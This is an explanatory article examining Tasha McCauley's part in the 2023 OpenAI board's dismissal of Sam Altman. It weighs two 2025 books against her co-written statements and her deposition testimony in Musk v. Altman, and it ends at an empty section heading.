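# Tasha McCauley's part in the 2025 book accounts of the OpenAI board crisis

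## McCauley, the OpenAI board and the sources for her role

Tasha McCauley is a technology entrepreneur who sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from November 2018 to November 2023. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and McCauley lost her board seat. Two books by journalists, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, both published in May 2025, reconstruct the episode. McCauley has rarely spoken about it, so working out what she thought and did means comparing the books with her few written or sworn statements.

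GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, lists her as a director. It describes her as a former chief executive of GeoSim Systems, which makes 3D city models, and a co-founder of Fellow Robots. The local news site Piedmont Exedra, reporting on her testimony in 2026, called her a tech entrepreneur and AI educator and, like other court reports, gave her name as Natasha McCauley. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* mentions her ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks causes by expected benefit and counts runaway AI among the gravest risks, but such ties are weak evidence for why she voted as she did.

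### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) recounts that the founders later decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract talent and raise large sums. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board early in 2018. McCauley joined that November, so the two never served together. OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019, after she had joined, as a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors could earn only up to a fixed limit. Microsoft invested billions of dollars for a minority stake but received no seat on the nonprofit's board.

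A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe care and loyalty to its mission, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra. He said that directors oversee the officers but leave the daily running to them, and that one of their most important duties is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. They may dismiss him if they conclude that he is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a witness for Musk, paid $1,500 an hour, and his opinions about OpenAI's own conduct rested on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, though his outline of a board's powers did not. OpenAI's bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

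At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so that majority was five. Three members worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The six who did not were McCauley; Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the venture capitalists Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left during the year, and nobody replaced them. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* quotes a podcast interview in which Hagey spoke of "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board".

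The departures left three employees and three independent directors, McCauley, Toner and D'Angelo. A majority was now four, and the independent directors and Sutskever together had four votes. With Altman and Brockman on the other side, the dismissal needed all four, including McCauley's. On the old board of nine, the same four would have been one vote short of a majority. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts all three departed directors as allies of Altman and regards Altman's failure to replace them as a remarkable blunder.

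The crisis began on Friday 17 November 2023, when the four directors dismissed Altman and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours. Talks about Altman's return began on 18 November, but on 19 November the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, and a letter threatening mass resignations unless the board stepped down drew 745 signatures from a staff of 770, including Sutskever's. Altman's return was settled late on 21 November and took effect the next day. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep a seat.

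### The two books

*The Optimist* is a biography of Altman by Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. The publisher's page gives 20 May 2025 as the publication date and "more than two hundred interviews" as the basis. Another blurb gives a figure of more than 250 and lists the people she talked to: Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors, co-founders, colleagues, investors and the companies he had backed, plus hours with Altman himself. The list does not mention OpenAI's directors as a group, although one of them, Sutskever, was a co-founder, and "colleagues" could cover almost anyone.

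In March 2025, before the book came out, the *Wall Street Journal* printed an excerpt about the boardroom events titled "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI". Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the excerpt drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. Mowshowitz guessed from the excerpt's content and timing that Murati was one of the main sources, but said he had no private knowledge of this.

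Hao's book is wider in scope and angrier. She had covered OpenAI since August 2019, when she spent three days inside the company for *MIT Technology Review*, and she presents it as the leading example of an industry that behaves like a colonial empire. She gives workers in Kenya and water activists in Chile some of the space that a corporate history would have given to the board. Her reporting on OpenAI is still extensive. *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with Hao, reports that the book draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, including 90 current or former OpenAI staff and another 40 people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. Hao also used correspondence and documents.

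Hao described her working method on a podcast with the technology critic Ed Zitron, *Empires of AI With Karen Hao* (2025). She interviewed OpenAI people in large batches over several weeks, trying to see things as they did, then deliberately stayed away from them to regain her distance. She had known some of them since 2019, so she could compare what they told her years apart. She also said on the podcast that Altman has "a loose relationship with the truth". She drew that conclusion from her reporting, but she also tells the story of how the board stopped believing him from that point of view.

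Altman gave Hagey hours of his time but would not speak to Hao. According to an interview with Hao that CCStartup reposted, OpenAI spent months promising her its cooperation but never gave it. Altman then announced on X that he and the company had taken part in only two books, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance, and that those authors at least were trying to get things right. Hagey could therefore check what the directors' side told her against Altman's own version. Hao had to get his side from other people and from documents, though she was also under no obligation to him for access.

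Hao told Zitron that she froze the manuscript in the first days of January 2025, and in her prologue, which a bookseller reprinted as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she writes of finishing the book that month. This was before Hagey's excerpt appeared, so Hao could not have copied her account of the board from it. The two books may still not be independent, because the entry on Hao's book at Kris Yotam's wiki states that both authors relied on similar sources. If the same two or three insiders described a meeting to both reporters, matching accounts of it may come from one person's memory.

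It is unclear whether McCauley was one of those insiders for either book. Hagey's list of interviewees is too general to tell. Hao's published totals include ninety OpenAI executives and employees, but McCauley was neither, and forty people from other AI companies. The totals do not describe the remaining 130 or so people, who could easily include a former director.

### Her own statements, and the lawsuit behind one of them

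When Altman returned, Toner made a short public comment about the board's ability to supervise the company. Gizmodo noted that McCauley said even less. McCauley has since commented publicly on three main occasions.

| Date | Statement | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Joint statement with Toner | The end of the WilmerHale review, the law firm's investigation of the firing, which OpenAI had commissioned |
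| 26 May 2024 | The Economist essay, written with Toner | A magazine article on whether AI companies can govern themselves |
| 2025 | McCauley's deposition | Sworn video testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, partly unsealed in January 2026 and played to the jury on 7 May 2026 |

The essay reached a wide audience partly because Toner gave an interview about the firing in the same week, and Fortune (2024) reported the two together. Toner and McCauley both put their names to the two written statements. McCauley speaks alone only in the deposition, so evidence of her role relies heavily on testimony from a legal dispute between other people.

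Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 conversion to a more ordinary for-profit structure, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Fortune (2026) reported that the damages would go to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI responded that Musk was trying to hobble a competitor of xAI, his own company.

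McCauley was a witness in the case, not a party to it. Her testimony mattered because much of the case depended on Altman's credibility. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reported that before the trial the court released thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley. The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. On its eighth day, the jury watched segments of McCauley's video testimony between the testimony of a former OpenAI safety employee called by Musk's lawyers and that of Schizer, their expert on nonprofits.

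On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, known as the statute of limitations. The jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and nobody asked them to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, so the verdict is not evidence for or against McCauley's account.

### How much each kind of evidence can bear

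McCauley's writing under her own name is the best guide to the case she wanted to make, because she had time to choose her words and nobody was steering her with questions. But she and Toner were defending a decision that had gone badly for them, four to six months after the event. They also shared a byline and wrote as "we", so a reader cannot tell which of them saw the thing described, or whether one of them cared about it much more than the other.

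Testimony under oath is better evidence of fact, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and opposing lawyers can question her. But its value depends heavily on how the lawyer phrased the question. Suppose a lawyer asks, "Did you lose confidence in him because he had misled you?" and the witness says yes. She has sworn to a loss of confidence and its cause, but the lawyer chose the cause and the word "misled", and she might have put it differently if asked an open question. McCauley's explanations in her own words therefore deserve more weight than her agreement with a lawyer's wording. She was also recalling events from more than a year earlier, and the jury saw only selected segments of the recording.

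Narration in the books is harder to assess because both authors describe events as though they had witnessed them. A sentence about what a director feared may rest on an interview with her, a colleague's recollection or a saved message. In her chapter *Gods and Demons*, for example, Hao writes that people worried about AI catastrophe came to see Altman "in the worst light possible", without naming them. The claim may well be accurate, and her ninety OpenAI interviews are a reason to take it seriously, but a reader cannot attribute that view to any particular person.

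Claims about "the board" need the most care because they are easy to attribute to any one director. According to an article that Hao adapted from her book for *The Atlantic*, summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the board discovered that Altman had not been forthcoming on a range of issues. It matters who discovered this and when. The four directors who voted against Altman did not all agree even that week: Sutskever had signed the employees' letter by the Monday, and D'Angelo stayed on to serve with the new directors. Readers can infer from a statement about the group what McCauley probably heard, but not what she thought of it.

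A match between a book and the deposition may not be independent confirmation, because McCauley may have been the book's source, a question that could not be answered above. If she told Hagey or Hao in 2024 about a conversation and then described it under oath in 2025, both accounts come from one witness. The match shows that she is consistent and that the author reported her fairly. It makes her version of the conversation only slightly more likely to be accurate, mainly because she was willing to repeat it under oath. Hagey's excerpt could also have influenced the testimony, since it was in print by the end of March 2025 and a witness who testified after that may have had her memory refreshed by reading it.

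A match would count for much more if the author had got the story from someone else. A record made at the time, such as the 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that Sutskever sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023, or an admission by someone with reason to deny it would also count for much more. There may be no such check on McCauley's private reasoning, because anyone else who knows about it must have learned it from her.

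## Her concerns about oversight before autumn 2023

McCauley joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure, which she thought would help it resist pressure from investors. By November 2023 she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Both quotations come from her deposition, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported it from the courtroom. The events behind this change run from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to the summer of 2023. She appears in most of them only as a member of the board, but she has an individual role in the accounts of a test in India and a proposed political donation.

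### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 approvals

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first telling its board, which Mowshowitz lists among the key facts in Hagey's excerpt. According to the live trial notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", but she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors supervise the company.

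Zilis, who was still a director at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern". She cannot have meant this literally, since Altman and Brockman were also on the board, but she probably meant to include McCauley. Zilis was not a neutral witness, as Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial, but she had been friendly enough with Altman to send him a message of support after his dismissal.

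OpenAI's directors had to judge whether the company was serving its mission, and they could not do that for a product they had not heard of, even though directors leave ordinary product decisions to managers. Management's silence about ChatGPT may have seemed less serious at the time than it did after the product succeeded.

In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt. This board, also called the Deployment Safety Board, consisted of OpenAI and Microsoft staff and reviewed models before release. Toner asked for the documentation and found that only one enhancement had been approved, according to TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). Neither summary gives McCauley a separate part in the discovery. Altman's statement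 was wrong, but without evidence of what he knew at the time, it is unclear whether he lied or misunderstood the status of the other two enhancements.

### The India test

Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. According to TBPN, Altman and Brockman did not mention the test in a six-hour board meeting that followed. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which also draws on Hagey's excerpt, adds that an employee told an independent director about it after the meeting. Neither outlet names the director.

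A 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz names McCauley as the board member whom an employee pulled aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Only McCauley and the employee took part in the conversation, so Hagey may have heard about it from one of them or from someone either of them told.

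Hao's *Atlantic* article lists one such incident among the issues on which Altman had not been forthcoming. Slashdot's summary describes it as a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols. The India test fits that description best, although the unapproved GPT-4 enhancements might fit it too. Hao credits the discovery to the board, but the *New Yorker* article shows that McCauley made it.

How much blame Altman deserves depends on what he knew. Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. The other summaries of the same excerpt support a weaker charge, that Microsoft broke the rule and Altman failed to report it. Even the weaker charge assumes he had heard about the breach by the time of the meeting. Some people inside OpenAI certainly had, and Jacob Hilton, a researcher there at the time, told the *New Yorker* that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

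### The Startup Fund

OpenAI announced a venture fund for AI start-ups in 2021. The fund held $175 million, and the directors assumed it belonged to the company. According to Hagey, a board member overheard someone mention it at a dinner party in summer 2023, and the directors later discovered that Altman personally owned it.

*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes at length from Toner's deposition, in which she identifies the diner as D'Angelo. Other founders and investors had asked him how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to find out, and the replies revealed that Altman owned the fund. Toner said the first worry was fairness, because OpenAI was giving engineering time to the fund's companies and its own investors might not benefit. The directors then became concerned that Altman had not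 disclosed his ownership, because he sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI.

In response to this concern, OpenAI executives first called the arrangement a temporary tax measure and later said it had been faster to set the fund up that way, according to TBPN. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, and TBPN reports that he took no fees and no carried interest, the share of profits that a fund's managers usually keep. In 2024 he handed the fund over to Ian Hathaway. *OpenAI benched Sam Altman again* (Eliaçık, 2024) presents this change as a repair to the fund's original structure.

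If Altman's answer is accurate, Toner overstated the matter when she spoke of his "financial stake". Her complaint about disclosure still holds, because a director can owe his colleagues information about a fund he owns even if he doesn't profit from it. McCauley presumably received D'Angelo's email along with the rest of the board, but none of these accounts describes her reaction.

### The search for directors and the Hurd donation

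The board seats that fell vacant in 2023 stayed empty, although Heath reports that OpenAI considered four AI safety specialists for them: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background". She agreed when a lawyer suggested that Altman was dragging his feet, but when asked whether he had caused the deadlock, she said only that he had contributed to it significantly.

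The only account of McCauley's thinking in this period comes from TBPN's summary. It describes her and Toner as frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge the risks of GPT models, while Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked the safety candidates the board wanted. The summary misspells McCauley's name as "McCamey" and describes her only together with Toner, so it is weak evidence of what she in particular felt. If it is right, she wanted a safety expert partly because she could not judge those risks herself.

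In her deposition, McCauley also raised a concern about independence. She recalled that Altman had proposed Bret Taylor, who joined the board after the firing and now chairs it. D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor, and she thought Taylor himself had raised his long connection with Altman as a possible conflict. She doubted that Taylor could make decisions without being "partial to Sam". Her recollection was hesitant, and both sides contributed to the deadlock over new directors. OpenAI had a hit product and billions of dollars from Microsoft, a respectable reason to want directors who had run businesses.

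Altman also tried to remove D'Angelo, one of the remaining directors. In April 2023 he emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora's product Poe used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. According to Toner, the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own rival models would disqualify someone, and Quora trained none. Brockman then offered a different reason, that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside the company. Toner concluded that the two men were looking for an excuse. She said other board members also raised questions, but did not say whether McCauley was among them.

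Toner named McCauley when she described the proposed donation. Altman suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's election campaign while he still expected Hurd to return to the board. Toner said he dropped the idea "because Tasha, Adam, and I all said it seemed very inappropriate". Heath introduces Hurd as a sitting congressman in talks to join, but Toner spoke of him coming "back onto the board", which places the episode after his departure in 2023. To Toner, the proposal showed "total disregard for the board's independence". It is not known whether McCauley judged it as harshly, but McCauley's objection is the clearest act of oversight that anyone attributes to her by name in this period.

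### Six factors and three "buckets"

In her deposition, McCauley agreed that each of six incidents a lawyer listed was among those that had led to the firing.

| What the lawyer put to her | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Altman's "foot-dragging" over adding an AI safety expert to the board | The failure to add independent members and a safety member "exacerbated our concerns, yes" |
| His claim that the safety board had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements | "Yes, that was a factor" |
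| His failure to disclose the India test | "Yes" |
| His failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release | "Yes" |
| His false report that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board | "Yes" |
| His false report that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety board review | "Yes", adding that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect" |

The last two items date from autumn 2023. Press reports can run separate items together. For example, SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, reports her as saying that Altman made the legal claim about GPT-4 Turbo before a launch in India. The lawyer asked about GPT-4 Turbo and the India test separately, and the two matters involved different models and were about a year apart.

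McCauley answered three of the questions with only "yes", so the descriptions of those incidents are the lawyer's. Her answer about the safety expert is more informative because she replaced the lawyer's wording with her own. The lawyer blamed Altman for "foot-dragging". McCauley described a process that "was unable to result in" new members, without blaming anyone, and said that it had made existing concerns worse.

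The published passage does not mention the Startup Fund, although Toner discussed it in detail and Al-Sibai interprets Hagey's excerpt as tracing the whole crisis to it. The omission does not show that McCauley thought the fund unimportant, because she was answering questions about incidents that a lawyer had picked. He may have raised the fund elsewhere or preferred to cover it with Toner. Toner did not call the fund decisive. According to Fortune, she testified that the directors had acted on what they called "a pattern of behavior".

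McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership, which The Mendocino Voice lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries expressed by OpenAI's senior leaders. The stalled search fits best under resistance to oversight, and the GPT-4 approvals fit under lies if Altman knew that his claim was false. The omissions about ChatGPT and India could fit under either. The senior leaders' complaints reached the independent directors mainly in autumn 2023, so her case before then rested on the other two buckets.

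She also described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and, according to SarkariForms, happened every few months. She said a "culture of lying" had spread to other leaders. These claims are much stronger than anything in her six answers. Altman replied in general terms under oath, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*.

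### Overseeing a chief executive the board did not trust

McCauley's testimony rests on the reasoning that a nonprofit board depends on the chief executive to tell it what the company is doing, so it cannot oversee him if it cannot believe what he says. Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, endorsed this principle at the trial, saying, "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem."

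The inference could hold even if Altman was forgetful rather than dishonest, since either way the directors would not learn from him about a safety breach he never mentioned. It is more open to challenge in assuming that they had no other good way of finding out. Toner learned the truth about the GPT-4 approvals by asking for documents, and D'Angelo learned who owned the fund by sending an email. The directors could also have asked the joint safety board to report breaches to them directly. Seen this way, the incidents up to the summer of 2023 were a good argument for better reporting but a weaker one for dismissing Altman.

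But requests of that kind work only when a director knows what to ask about. Altman had made a claim about the three enhancements, so Toner had something to check. Nobody had mentioned India, and McCauley heard about it just after hours of briefing, only because an employee asked her. A reporting rule might have caught the breach if staff had been willing to bypass Altman.

The Hurd donation counts against the strongest form of her conclusion. Altman told the directors what he wanted to do, they objected, and he gave it up. The board could therefore restrain him when he brought it a plan, but it lacked a dependable way to learn about the things he did not bring.

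New directors might have provided stronger oversight, especially a safety expert who could question OpenAI's researchers on technical matters. Adding them would have been a far milder step than firing the chief executive. But the search had been deadlocked for about a year, and once Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left, the three employees on the board could block any candidate the independent directors proposed.

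## The remark about Toner and the decision to fire Altman

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a policy paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever later remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Altman was unhappy, and wrote in an email quoted by Futurism that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper as an academic policy recommendation. People familiar with the dispute told *The New York Times* that Altman also raised the question of whether she should stay on the board.

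Sutskever also disliked the paper. In his deposition in *Musk v. Altman* on 1 October 2025, he called it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had supported it at least once. But he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the firing, so a director could object to Toner's paper without being an ally of Altman.

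### What Altman told Sutskever

According to Hagey's excerpt, which Mowshowitz summarises, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper. McCauley had not said this. Mowshowitz calls Altman's claim the most egregious lie in the story, a phrase he credits to Hagey.

Removing a director took four votes. Altman had his own vote and could probably count on Brockman, who had backed him against D'Angelo in April. Sutskever was at least open to removing Toner, and McCauley would have been the fourth vote. If Sutskever believed that McCauley already wanted Toner out, he had reason to think his own vote would decide whether Toner was removed. There is no evidence that Altman was counting votes this way, and he may simply have hoped that Toner would resign.

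McCauley, Sutskever and Toner have since testified, McCauley and Sutskever in depositions. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) includes notes from the courtroom on Toner's account.

| Source | Account of the remark |
|---|---|
| Hagey's excerpt, in Mowshowitz's summary | Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of the paper. McCauley had not said it. |
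| Toner's testimony, in Field and Lopatto's notes | Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign. That director said she never had. |
| McCauley's deposition | A lawyer described a misrepresentation that she had said Toner should "obviously" leave. She agreed that it was among the incidents behind the firing. |
| Sutskever's deposition | He discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman but did not remember the specifics. |

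Hagey's excerpt and Toner's testimony agree that Altman made the remark to Sutskever. In the published passage of McCauley's deposition, the lawyer does not say whom Altman told. The accounts also differ on how strong the supposed remark was, since suggesting that a colleague resign is milder than saying she should obviously go. Sutskever, who is supposed to have heard the remark, did not recall such a conversation two years later. His answer does not confirm the story, but it does not retract anything he told the other directors at the time either.

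McCauley can vouch for only one part of the accusation, which is whether she ever said that Toner should leave. As far as anyone has reported, she was not present when Altman spoke to Sutskever, so she must have learned of the remark from Sutskever or from someone he had told. Altman might have exaggerated a milder comment she made about the paper, but none of these accounts describes her discussing the paper with him. If she never did, it is hard to see what he could have misunderstood.

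*The New Yorker* reported in December 2023 that Altman admitted he had handled the attempt to remove Toner clumsily. His admission supports the claim that he tried to remove her, but it does not settle whether he invented McCauley's opinion.

People who accept the story still disagree about its importance. Mowshowitz thinks lying to one director about another to gain control of the board was sufficient grounds for dismissal. Lopatto's courtroom note lists Altman's lack of candour about the Startup Fund first, then mentions "some drama" over the paper. McCauley answered the lawyer's question about the remark with only "yes", so her testimony doesn't show how important she thought it was. It must have mattered to her that, unlike the other incidents, this one involved a statement about her own words, which she could check against her own memory. To judge the GPT-4 approvals, she had to rely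 on documents and colleagues.

### The approaches by Sutskever and Murati

Robertson and colleagues reported that, according to Toner's testimony, the firing began when Sutskever asked to talk and expressed serious concerns about Altman. In his deposition, Sutskever also referred to a conversation with Toner about Altman's management problems. He had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. Nothing in his testimony suggests that he went to McCauley first or spoke to her alone. He agreed when a lawyer listed D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as the directors he had been talking to.

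The 2026 *New Yorker* article says these discussions went on in secret for weeks. It is unclear whether they began before or after Altman's remark about McCauley. If the remark came first, her denial may have been one reason Sutskever went to the independent directors, though he already had others.

Two accounts differ on how many board members heard a remark Sutskever made about Altman. According to Slashdot's summary of Hao's *Atlantic* article, Sutskever told three board members that Altman was not the person to have "the finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the mental abilities of a human). In the *New Yorker* version, he said nearly the same thing to one fellow board member. Hao's version implies that McCauley heard it, because the three can only have been the independent directors. The board member in the *New Yorker* version could be any of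 those three.

Murati had already criticised Altman's management in a document she wrote on 30 September 2022 and apparently shared with him, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. According to Hagey's excerpt, Brockman, who reported to Murati, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman also brought the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If this is right, he was trying to block one of the few ways the directors could learn about the company without him.

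Who started the conversation between Murati and the directors is less clear. Mowshowitz writes that Murati came to the board with her complaints. Murati told *The New Yorker* that "the board sought feedback, and I shared what I was seeing". Both accounts could be true if Murati hinted at her complaints and a director then asked about them. Toner mentions Murati's "conversations with us", which presumably includes McCauley, but this does not show that McCauley and Murati ever spoke alone.

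McCauley does seem to have acted on her own initiative once, when, according to press coverage of the crisis, she tried to talk to OpenAI's executives without Altman present. The date and the executives' names are unclear, so Murati may or may not have been one of them. If any of those talks took place, McCauley heard some of the senior leaders' complaints herself before she testified about them.

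### Sutskever's memo

After some of these discussions, the independent directors wanted evidence. Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely been the one who asked him for screenshots, but he acknowledged that all three might have asked together. McCauley's part in the request is therefore uncertain.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman, accusing him on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He had already told the independent directors this, and they had expressed concern. He testified that he thought the right response was "termination". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent that to the board as well.

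According to TBPN's digest of Hagey's excerpt, Sutskever sent Toner self-destructing PDFs. Sutskever testified that he sent the memo to the independent directors, and *The New Yorker* also reports three recipients, so McCauley almost certainly received it. *The New Yorker* puts the total at about seventy pages of Slack messages and human resources documents, some of them photographed with a phone. Perhaps this exceeds the memo's 52 pages because it also includes the Brockman memo.

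Much of the memo concerned conflict among managers, and one part covered Jakub Pachocki, another research leader. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's excerpt, Sutskever's search for a way to replace Altman began with this dispute. Sutskever was thus compiling evidence about a quarrel in which he had a personal stake. McCauley and the others had a reason to check that evidence, although his stake did not make it false.

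The item most clearly connected to safety concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Altman had told Murati that the legal department did not think it needed review by the joint safety board. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati testified this was untrue. She found that Altman and the lawyer Jason Kwon were telling her different things, and she sent the model to the safety board anyway. Hagey also writes that OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him.

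According to the Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer made a larger accusation at the trial, contending that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Schizer, the nonprofit expert, then took this as a premise for his opinion. Murati's testimony undercuts that accusation. The remaining charge is that Altman misreported legal advice in a way that could have led a colleague to skip a safety check. McCauley's answer, that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect", concerned only what Altman had said about the lawyers.

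Murati supplied those screenshots, and Sutskever put them in the memo without asking Kwon about them. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever in 2025, he did not know whether the model had gone through review or whether Altman had opposed it. McCauley was relying on Sutskever's selection from Murati's material. Screenshots are still better evidence than memory because they preserve what people wrote at the time, but the person who picks them can leave out the surrounding messages.

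### The driving force in each book

Hagey and Hao both give Sutskever the leading part. Hagey writes that he had been waiting for the board to change enough that Altman could be replaced. When a lawyer read him that sentence during his deposition, he confirmed it and said he had been waiting for a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". He also testified that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article. She must have learned of his plan from someone else, so his confirmation corroborates her account.

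Hagey was less accurate about Sutskever's expectations. In her excerpt, he expected OpenAI's employees to cheer the firing, but he testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. If Hagey could be right about a director's plans but wrong about his state of mind, there is reason to be careful with similar sentences about McCauley.

Murati comes second in Hagey's account, as the source of much of the evidence. Hao's book also includes her. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about the book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, describes her as having raised Altman's management with the board. According to Field, some accounts have Murati more or less starting the internal discussion, while Toner starts the story with Sutskever. Murati may have complained to Sutskever before he approached Toner, in which case both could be right.

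The books differ more over motive. Mowshowitz reads Hagey's excerpt as a story of ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, in which fear of AI catastrophe played no part in the firing. Al-Sibai concludes from the same excerpt that power struggles were the ultimate cause. Hao, in Slashdot's summary, puts more weight on safety. In her account, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the firing, and Sutskever feared what Altman would do with AGI. Neither book, in these summaries, presents McCauley as the instigator. She appears in Hagey's account mainly because Altman allegedly attributed a remark to her that she had not made.

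### Why she voted for dismissal

On 16 November 2023, the day before the public announcement, McCauley, Toner, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document ending Altman's employment and naming Murati interim chief executive. Field describes the decision as unanimous among the four.

*The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of what they already believed, that Altman held the future of humanity in his hands and could not be trusted with it. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors saw the documents as "proof". "Confirmation" describes McCauley's reaction better, because she had heard about the India test from an employee and objected to the Hurd donation long before she saw a memo. Hao also writes that, before Sutskever spoke to the three directors, the board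 had discovered that Altman had not been forthcoming.

Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. For McCauley, those concerns probably did so by showing that people inside the company had the same trouble with Altman as the directors. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes Murati's worry about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". The remark about Toner would be an example of this among board members.

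In her deposition, McCauley gave two further reasons. The first was a "culture of lying", which she blamed on people in the company who "were copying that behavior", according to Field and Lopatto. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) presents this concern as the reason for her vote. But she was seldom at OpenAI, and she said the board was "hearing about" the culture from others. The second was growing doubt about the nonprofit's oversight of the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

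McCauley has not presented these points as one argument, but together they partly explain why she did not settle for better reporting. A new reporting rule can give directors information that a chief executive forgot to pass on, but it helps much less with one who misreports what directors say to each other and is trying to remove one of them. If she expected more dangerous models soon, waiting for another incident would also have seemed riskier than it had a year earlier.

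### Objections to the process

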